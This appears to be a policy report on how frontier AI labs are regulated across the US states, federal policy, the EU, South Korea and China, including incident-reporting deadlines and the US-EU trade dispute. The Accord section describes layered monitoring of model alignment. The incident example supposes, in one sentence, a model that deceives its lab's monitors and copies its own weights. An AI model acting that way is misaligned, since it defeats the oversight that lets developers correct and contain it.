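All frontier developers will have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to New York's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new office there will administer the Act and can write detailed rules. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power, so New York's requirements can change much more than California's without a new vote in the legislature.

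Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the amendments, describes a 72-hour deadline for labs to report an incident, maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and no right for private individuals to sue under the Act. A lab that operates in both New York and California will probably work to New York's deadline, since a report filed within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit.

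### Voluntary vetting before release

The federal government has no comparable law. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary procedure instead. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, which the two can choose together. These partners get the model before the public does, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or permit.

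It is less clear what officials should do with the access. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not mention testing and gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology only a consultative role. The institute houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

US officials went through the finished White House framework for testing AI models with more than a dozen companies on 4 August, according to Gao Ya's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). They told the companies that the framework would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that they would not publish the details. The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

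The exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. A lab can switch off a closed model if someone discovers a danger, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A check before release is therefore more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Gao Ya that the arrangement is a "soft compliance system", because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House regards its model as a security risk. Events in June support her view. Anthropic received an export order even though it had given the government access to Fable 5 before release, so a lab that skips the procedure would expect to be treated at least as harshly.

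### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A lab monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

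The two-page Accord had no dates. The companies agreed some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
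| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline to finish. The commitment to hold a board meeting is even weaker, since the companies only "aim" to do so. The Accord creates no legal requirement or penalty, though Trump called it morally binding.

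State law might still give the promises some force. If a large lab told the public that an auditor had approved its controls when none had, California's attorney general could argue that the lab had made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The companies also have political reasons to comply. One of the task force's vice-chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. The task force had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). A lab that ignored the Accord would be unlikely to get a favourable mention in that report.

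### Congress and the state laws

The administration wants to replace the many state AI rules with one light set of federal rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws and considered using federal funds to pressure the states. A president cannot repeal a state law, so blocking these laws requires action by Congress or the courts. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A White House policy framework would have federal law override state AI laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* lists it as an unenacted proposal.

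A bipartisan draft bill in Congress from June 2026 would create federal rules and temporarily suspend certain state laws. Another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is before the House of Representatives. Neither has become law, so SB 53 still applies in full, and New York's Act will apply from January.

The labs disagree about what should replace the state laws. In August, Gao Ya described OpenAI's plan to encourage California, New York, Illinois and other states to pass similar laws, and then have Congress adopt the result nationwide. Google preferred that an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, check voluntary audits. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests and wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models. It opposed overriding state laws unless the federal replacement was at least as strong.

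### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so it covers an American chatbot with customers in Seoul. Providers must tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI and label its output.

Article 32 adds safety duties for the largest models. The government's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's, and adds criteria for how advanced and risky the model is. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act sets no number of days for reporting an incident.

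Under Article 36, a foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it is large enough. It needs one if it meets any of these tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year

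The Korean representative submits the safety results and deals with the ministry. If the representative breaks the rules, the law treats the company as having broken them. The role is closer to a point of contact than that of the EU's authorised representative, who has to report a provider it suspects of breaking the rules.

A company that appoints no representative or ignores a corrective order can face a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. No large lab will change a model to avoid a fine that small, but a lab could still lose contracts with Korean companies and government bodies if the ministry issued a public order against it.

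### China

China controls access to its market more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under them, a company that offers the public a chatbot or similar service capable of shaping public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally or for research.

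A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, shows what the assessment involves. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering topics from discrimination to threats to state power, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse. The document requires anyone who builds a service on another company's model to choose a registered one, so a Shanghai start-up can't put a Chinese interface on GPT or Claude and offer it to the public.

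Separate rules on labelling have applied since September 2025. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a hidden label in the file's metadata, as well as a noticeable label if the content could mislead people. Social media platforms check for the hidden label and add a warning if they find it.

If a foreign service does not comply, the regulator can have it blocked. This affects foreign companies that want to stay in the market, such as Apple. Apple uses ChatGPT in its AI features elsewhere, but Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would work with Alibaba on iPhones in China.

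These rules put little pressure on the leading American labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they have no sales there to lose and no reason to train their models to meet Chinese rules on political content. Their absence is partly their own choice. OpenAI cut off API access from China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based.

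### The United Kingdom and Japan

The British government promised binding rules for the most powerful models in 2024, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the labs' consent. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it contains no fines. Labs have reasons to stay on good terms with both governments, but neither requires them to file a fixed set of documents.

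### The main regimes compared

The EU row covers models with systemic risk. The Chinese reporting deadline comes from a general 2025 cybersecurity rule, and the maximum fine comes from the amended Cybersecurity Law. Neither comes from the measures on generative AI.

| Regime | Trigger | Documents owed | Incident deadline | Regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Technical documentation, training-data summary; safety framework and Model Report under the Code | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
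| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, report on each model, summaries of internal risks | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier models, with key definitions close to California's | Transparency report on each model | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
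| White House Accord | Signature | Roadmap for safety controls | None | None | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP and other criteria for safety duties | Results of risk management | No fixed number of days | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |
| China's generative AI measures | Public services that can shape opinion | Security assessment, algorithm registration | 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension or blocking; fines up to 10 million yuan |

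The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a lab with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million in the EU, $1 million per violation in California and about $20,000 in South Korea. A lab that wants to limit its legal risk will design its procedures for the EU rules first and then check what else other governments require.

### One stolen model, three jurisdictions

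Suppose a San Francisco lab has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, sells it in the EU, California and South Korea, and has signed the EU's Code. On the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, its security team discovers that an intruder has copied the weights. On 12 March the lab learns that hackers used the stolen model to shut down a hospital in Munich, and that a patient died as a result.

| What the lab learns | EU | California | South Korea |
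|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: someone has stolen the weights | Report to the AI Office by 6 March | No report due under SB 53 | Report by 2 March if the general network law applies |
| 12 March: the hospital attack and the death | Report the disruption by 14 March and the death by 22 March | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by 27 March; warn an authority by 13 March if more lives are in imminent danger | No new fixed deadline under the AI Basic Act |

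South Korea's tightest deadline comes from an older law, the Network Act, which gives online service providers 24 hours to report a hacking incident to the ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency. The act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, but the lab could argue that a theft from servers in Oregon does not affect them. That argument would be much weaker if the intruder had also taken Korean customers' conversations. Korean privacy law would then normally require another report within 72 hours, and the EU's data-protection law sets the same limit for European customers.

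California's treatment of the theft is the strangest result. On 1 March the lab knows that criminals have a model capable of attacking hospitals, but the theft is not yet a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. If the model had deceived the lab's monitors and copied its own weights, the lab might have had to report within 15 days even if nobody had been hurt.

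The reports overlap heavily, since all the authorities would want to know what happened, when, which model was involved and what the lab has done about it. One team could write a core account on the first day and adapt it for each authority. But the deadlines start at different times. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion may be enough to start the deadline, while California counts from discovery. An early report may contain mistakes, but SB 53 lets a lab amend it later.

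Secrecy could bring American and EU rules into conflict. California can pass incident reports to the federal government, which might respond with an export order like the one in June. If that order covered the model's weights or technical details, the lab would need an American licence to send them to Brussels, even if the Commission had demanded them for an evaluation under Article 92. The lab would then have to break American or EU rules, or persuade one side to give way. An ordinary incident report is unlikely to cause this conflict, since it can describe a theft without including anything that would help someone run the model.

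California's emergency office can reduce duplication by accepting a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A lab that chooses this option violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. New York's Act has a similar option. Neither state offers this option for EU rules, although the EU's deadlines are often shorter than California's. The White House Accord would not qualify either, because it has no standard for reporting incidents to a government.

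### An attempt to align the rules

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Norway, Spain and Singapore. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they made three requests:

- AI companies should test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. The signatories want these tests to be mandatory.
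- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should consider a new international body to set standards, check compliance and bring governments together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

The second request would help the lab in the example most. If the AI Office, California and South Korea accepted the same form and shared it with one another, the lab could send one report instead of several. But the statement does not require signatories to change their laws or share any reports, and it places no duty on companies. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. Without the United States, the signatories have power over most frontier labs only as customers and as regulators of their own markets.

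## The dispute between the US and the EU over digital rules

The United States has opposed European regulation of its technology companies since early 2025, using tariff threats, trade investigations and visa bans. Most of these measures targeted the EU's laws on online platforms and competition, not the AI Act. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but it left the duties of model developers in force.

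### How a dispute between governments changes a company's risk

A lab facing only the Commission would compare the likely fine with the cost of complying. A threat of trade retaliation also brings the lab's home government and Europe's exporters into the dispute.

Suppose the Commission is considering the maximum fine of €600 million for a lab with a turnover of €20 billion. EU countries sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If Washington responded by raising tariffs on those goods by one percentage point, the extra duty would be about €5.3 billion a year at the same level of trade, nearly nine times the fine. European carmakers would bear part of that cost although they had no part in the lab's conduct. Their governments would then have a reason to ask the Commission for a smaller fine or none.

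A lab can't rely on American pressure to protect it from EU enforcement. Despite American threats, the Commission fined Google in September 2025, X in December 2025 and Google again in July 2026. The lab also has no control over negotiations between the US and the EU. The US could drop a complaint about AI rules in return for better terms on cars, and a lab that had delayed compliance in the hope of a pause would then be behind its competitors.

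The dispute also exposes European developers to American retaliation. On 16 December 2025 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) warned that it might impose fees or restrictions on European service companies. Neowin's *US warns EU of retaliatory action over "discriminatory" tech policies* lists the nine companies the USTR named: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. Mistral AI is the only one whose main business is building AI models. It could lose American customers because the Commission had fined a social network, and complying with the law would not reduce that risk.

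### What the American measures targeted

The US objects to several kinds of European rules. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that limits how the largest platforms may treat rivals and users. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and transparency on platforms. Some member states also levy digital services taxes on the revenue of large online companies.

| Date | American action | Main target |
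|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance criticises European regulation at a summit in Paris | AI rules, the DSA and privacy law |
| 21 February 2025 | President Trump signs a memorandum that threatens tariffs | Digital services taxes, fines and platform rules |
| April 2025 | The US Mission to the EU writes to the Commission | The AI Act's draft Code of Practice |
| 25 August 2025 | Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes, the DSA and the DMA |
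| 5 September 2025 | Trump threatens a trade investigation | A €2.95 billion competition fine on Google |
| 16 December 2025 | USTR names nine European companies | Fines, taxes, lawsuits and directives |
| 23 December 2025 | The State Department bars five Europeans from the country | The DSA and campaigns against disinformation |
| June 2026 | Trump threatens a 100% tariff | New digital services taxes |
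| 24 July 2026 | Trump announces a trade investigation | An €890 million DMA fine on Google |
| September 2026 | The US joins X's court case against the Commission | A €120 million DSA fine |

Only Vance's speech and the April letter dealt directly with AI regulation. Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. The April letter, which Bloomberg reported, objected to the draft Code of Practice, but the Commission published the Code in July.

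The other measures mostly followed fines or taxes. Kroet reported that Trump called the September 2025 fine "very unfair" and threatened a proceeding to nullify it. The June 2026 tariff threat, covered in Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*, applied only to countries planning new digital taxes. In September the US government also went to court to back Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine on X, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

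Thierry Breton, a French former commissioner who oversaw the DSA, is the best known of the five Europeans under US visa bans. The others lead organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Breton was also responsible for the AI Act when the Commission proposed it, but American officials justified the bans by accusing the five of pressing American platforms to censor speech. The bans cost no company any money, but they could affect enforcement of the AI Act, because officials may worry that fining an American lab would get them barred from the United States.

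The American administration mainly argues that European digital rules discriminate against American companies. Fortune (2025) quotes USTR's complaint that the EU keeps trying to "restrict, limit, and deter" the competitiveness of American service providers. The think tank ITIF takes a similar view of the DMA in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), but prefers a negotiated solution. The Commission answers that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*.

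The charge of bias against American companies has some basis for the DMA, because most of the companies large enough to fall under it are American. It is weaker for the AI Act, whose compute thresholds apply to any developer, including Mistral AI. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October 2026 that the Commission had also sent requests for information to some Chinese companies. If the Commission's first fines under the Act all go to American labs, the complaint will return, but equal treatment could produce the same result because most of the leading labs are American.

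### How a trade investigation works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The US Trade Representative then turned to Section 301 to address many of the same complaints, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026). In March it announced investigations of the EU and 15 other economies over excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules.

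On 21 July, 25 American lawmakers asked Trump to act against Europe's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They wanted an investigation of the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google. Trump announced an immediate investigation and wrote that the EU would "pay a very big price" (quoted in Euronews, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*).

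Trump's post did not itself open a case. According to TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026), USTR would normally have to publish a notice, define what it was investigating, collect comments and, where appropriate, hold hearings before deciding whether the EU's measures justified tariffs, and on which products. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* reports that USTR had not completed the formal opening by 27 July and that a full investigation would take months. By then the threat had lasted more than half a year, since Transport Topics had reported in December 2025 that the government was preparing a case.

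If a notice covered all EU digital regulation, the case could include the AI Act and give the US government a legal basis to retaliate if the EU fined OpenAI or Anthropic. A notice limited to the Google fine would hardly affect AI labs.

In November 2026 USTR did finish one set of investigations, finding that practices relating to manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026). The EU is among the 14, all of which face new tariffs under a US proposal (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). The finding does not concern AI, but a government that wants lower tariffs on its machinery can offer concessions in any area, including digital rules.

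In summer 2026, the US and the EU also began direct talks on technology policy, called the "digital dialogue". Critics see it as a privileged channel for the US to lobby against EU rules under threat of tariffs, according to an article on Gay Pages, *Google fine ‘creates uncertainty’ for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said that the July fine on Google had put the dialogue at risk.

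### Companies ask for a pause

While the US government concentrated on platform laws, the main public campaign to delay the AI Act came from companies in Europe. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral AI, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would keep European industry from using AI as quickly as its competitors.

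American companies wanted a delay too. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had called in June for a pause. The leading labs took different public positions. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, while Google signed it but warned that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development and use of AI. Mistral AI both asked for the pause and signed the Code within a few weeks. These actions are compatible, because a company can prefer a later deadline and still prepare for the existing one.

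The Commission rejected the request on 4 July and said there would be no pause and no grace period. The duties for general-purpose models began the next month, as planned.

Some European politicians continued to press for a delay. In June, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson had called for a pause. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on the EU's competitiveness, proposed that the EU pause the next stage of the Act, which covers high-risk systems, until it better understood the drawbacks. In November, France and Germany backed a 12-month delay for the same rules. By then the debate was mainly about high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and much less about the models.

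### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also change EU data and privacy law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Without the amendments, most of the high-risk rules would have applied six days later, from 2 August.

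The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that technical standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case the work took too long. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates and makes several other changes that affect AI companies:

| Rule | What changed |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | They start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late |
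| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys | They start on 2 August 2028, a year late |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | New bans apply from 2 December 2026 |
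| General-purpose models | The start dates of the duties and of the Commission's enforcement powers did not change |

The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* and The National Law Review confirm that the Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

For example, a Dutch firm that sells software for ranking job applicants got 16 more months to meet the high-risk rules, but the American lab whose model runs inside that software got no extra time to document the model, assess its systemic risks or report incidents. The lab may still have benefited indirectly, because the Dutch firm could wait longer before demanding detailed evidence about the model for its own compliance.

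The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over labs that sell their own products. With some exceptions, the Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. A group therefore can't avoid the Office by having one subsidiary train a model and another sell a chatbot built on it. For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million for each day of delay.

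The Regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice for models through a formal implementing act, but labs can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Civil-society groups mostly opposed the package. In November 2025 more than 120 organisations called the planned Digital Omnibus the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Their criticism covered the privacy changes as well as the AI Act, so it is too broad to describe what happened to the Act's duties for AI models. It is stronger for high-risk systems, because the delay means that a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects in 2027 will have fewer protections than the original Act promised.

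### Whether American pressure caused the delay

Some evidence suggests that American pressure contributed to the Omnibus. The Commission proposed it three months after a trade deal in which the EU and the US promised to address unjustified digital trade barriers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that EU officials had discussed changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. Trade fears have also influenced at least one debate inside the Commission. In 2025 Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, argued for postponing a competition fine on Google, according to the article on Gay Pages.

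But the Commission imposed that fine within days, and its earlier refusal to pause the AI Act came just before a deadline Trump had set for higher tariffs on the EU. If the Commission had wanted to offer concessions on the Act in exchange for a better trade deal, July 2025 would have been the obvious time.

The official explanation for the delay is that companies and governments were not ready. According to the Regulation's recitals, technical standards were late, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that had to supervise the rules. Europe's standards bodies had been due to finish in 2025, but their work ran into 2026. Gao Ya, citing a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank, reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single contact point for supervision, although the deadline was August 2025. Without finished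 standards and working authorities, manufacturers can't easily prove that their products comply or get help from a regulator.

The delay in standards explains the new dates well, but not every other change in the package. Lawmakers weakened the duty on staff training, which is unrelated to standards, because of the burden they said it put on companies, especially small ones. That change came from the wider European campaign for competitiveness, which governments as well as businesses supported.

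The choice of which rules to delay also fits the European explanations better than the American one. The April 2025 letter objected to the Code for general-purpose models, which most directly concerns American labs. If Washington had dictated the amendments, the duties behind that Code would have been the first candidates for a delay. Instead, the EU kept them, gave the AI Office more authority over the labs' products and let its fining powers take effect nine days after Trump's July threat. However, the EU also had much less practical reason to delay those duties, since they had already applied for a year and companies had a finished Code to follow, so keeping them does not prove that the EU stood up to Washington on models.

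The Commission's work programme of 11 February 2025 announced the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Vance attacked European AI rules in Paris on the same day. His speech can't have caused the withdrawal, which was already in print, but months of American lobbying may have contributed to it. Members of the European Parliament have since called for the directive's revival, and the Commission was still defending its withdrawal in October 2026, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

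The delay would probably have happened without Trump, because unfinished standards made the old date impractical and European companies and governments wanted more time. American pressure made it harder for the Commission to refuse them, but nobody has published evidence that this pressure determined the new dates.

### After the November 2026 midterms

By autumn 2026 the Commission was trying to persuade other governments to accept stricter rules. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed slower frontier AI development (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). She acknowledged Washington's concern that international regulation would hold back innovation, but argued that good rules build the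 trust that innovation needs. Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax".

The US and the EU also disagree about what international meetings are for. Tanner and colleagues describe how, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, the American speaker stressed adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. The two still cooperate where their interests coincide. In June, for example, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals.

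On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voter surveys suggested worries about AI and data centres had influenced the result, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. EU officials hoped a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies would make a global pact more likely. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the same aim through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argues that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

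EU leaders discussed AI at a summit in Dublin on 13 November (*EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, Euronews, 2026). The civil-society groups that want fuller enforcement of the AI Act also asked the leaders to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. In the European Parliament's October debate, there was broad support for talks with both the United States and China, but members disagreed about how far governments should regulate AI.

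The election gives Brussels new people to talk to in Washington, but the Trump administration still negotiates for the United States. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, can hold hearings and pass bills on testing or incident reports, but Trump can veto the bills, and Congress can't sign an international agreement in his place. It would also need a new law to take back the tariff powers in Section 301. Trump's administration proposed its new tariffs on European goods three weeks after the election. He will still have more than a year and a half in office when the next UN dialogue on AI takes place in New York in May 2027.

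## Loss of trust and the search for alternatives to American models

The American order of June 2026 cut foreign customers off from Anthropic's two best models for 18 days. Politicians in Europe and Canada responded by calling for AI that Washington could not switch off, but most businesses kept buying American products. Among German companies that use AI, the share with American AI products was higher after the cut-off than a year earlier. Chinese open-weight models were becoming more popular with software developers, but that trend began before June, and price is a major reason for it.

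### How a political event becomes a commercial risk

Customers can lose access to a model because of a dispute that doesn't involve them. According to *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026), European businesses were unsettled to learn that a foreign government could take away a tool they used every day, without warning or appeal. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of Accenture, said that almost nobody had taken this possibility seriously before.

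A buyer can put a rough price on the risk:

expected yearly loss = chance of a cut-off in a year × length in days × cost per day

Suppose a Belgian insurer thinks there is a 5% chance of another 18-day cut-off each year, and would lose €100,000 for each day without the model. Its expected loss is €90,000 a year. It would make sense to pay €50,000 a year to keep a second model tested and ready, but not to spend €2 million rebuilding all its software around a weaker model. If the insurer thought a cut-off would last a year, its expected loss would be about €1.8 million, and the rebuild would look much more reasonable.

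The June cut-off was short, and substitutes were available. A week into the ban, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that the economic harm would be modest because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and remained on sale. It also noted that European public administrations and critical infrastructure did not yet rely heavily on leading American models. The main exception was cyber defence, where the strongest model matters more.

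### What governments said

Two days after the order, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it showed the danger of relying on a few American providers, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). He had already launched a $2.3 billion national AI strategy on 4 June, The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reported. The strategy includes a national supercomputer and aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

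In April, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called Anthropic's own decision to withhold an earlier version of Mythos from the public "responsible", according to Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026). Carney objected instead to dependence on suppliers that another government controls.

In France, the presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. French leaders urged the government to speed up its support for Mistral AI. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that cutting off foreigners' access to digital services was becoming normal. The European AI Forum, an industry group, wanted an immediate summit rather than more strategy papers.

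The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" but called the problem a shared challenge, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak.

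Some of the loudest warnings came from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call", according to The Logic's *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives*. Knowledge Atlas, the Chinese developer better known as Z.ai, told customers that frontier AI should not be subject to withdrawal at any moment. Both companies sell models that customers can run on their own hardware, so the warnings also promoted their products.

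### Access to the strongest models

Before the order, foreign governments were already worried about access to Anthropic's strongest models. In spring 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave a small group of American organisations access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. The EU got access about two months later, according to AI Frontiers. During such a gap, American defenders can find flaws that European organisations don't yet know they have.

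Accounts differ on how far access had spread by June. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries had it, including Japan and South Korea. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) described talks with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as the first step beyond the United States and Britain, but it also lists ENISA among the organisations that lost access. Gordon's account is more plausible because it fits the earlier European access that AI Frontiers describes.

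The order made access a diplomatic matter, since Anthropic could not restore it on its own. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Brussels also negotiated with the White House.

Foreign partners remained at a disadvantage after the controls ended. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was cleared for American organisations and that the company would "coordinate with the government" to expand access to other partners at home and abroad, according to MLex (2026). A hospital network in Spain could still have to wait for a decision involving American officials, even though the formal licence requirement had ended.

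OpenAI had offered a cybersecurity model to European partners and EU bodies that spring, and Japan suggested after the order against Anthropic that it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences. A second American supplier helps if the US government's dispute is with only one company, but much less if officials are worried about powerful models in general. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

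Salla's objection makes sense for a public release, where criminals could use the model too. It is weaker when only vetted defenders get access, because keeping Mythos out of European security agencies would not stop an attacker elsewhere from using a similar model against European software.
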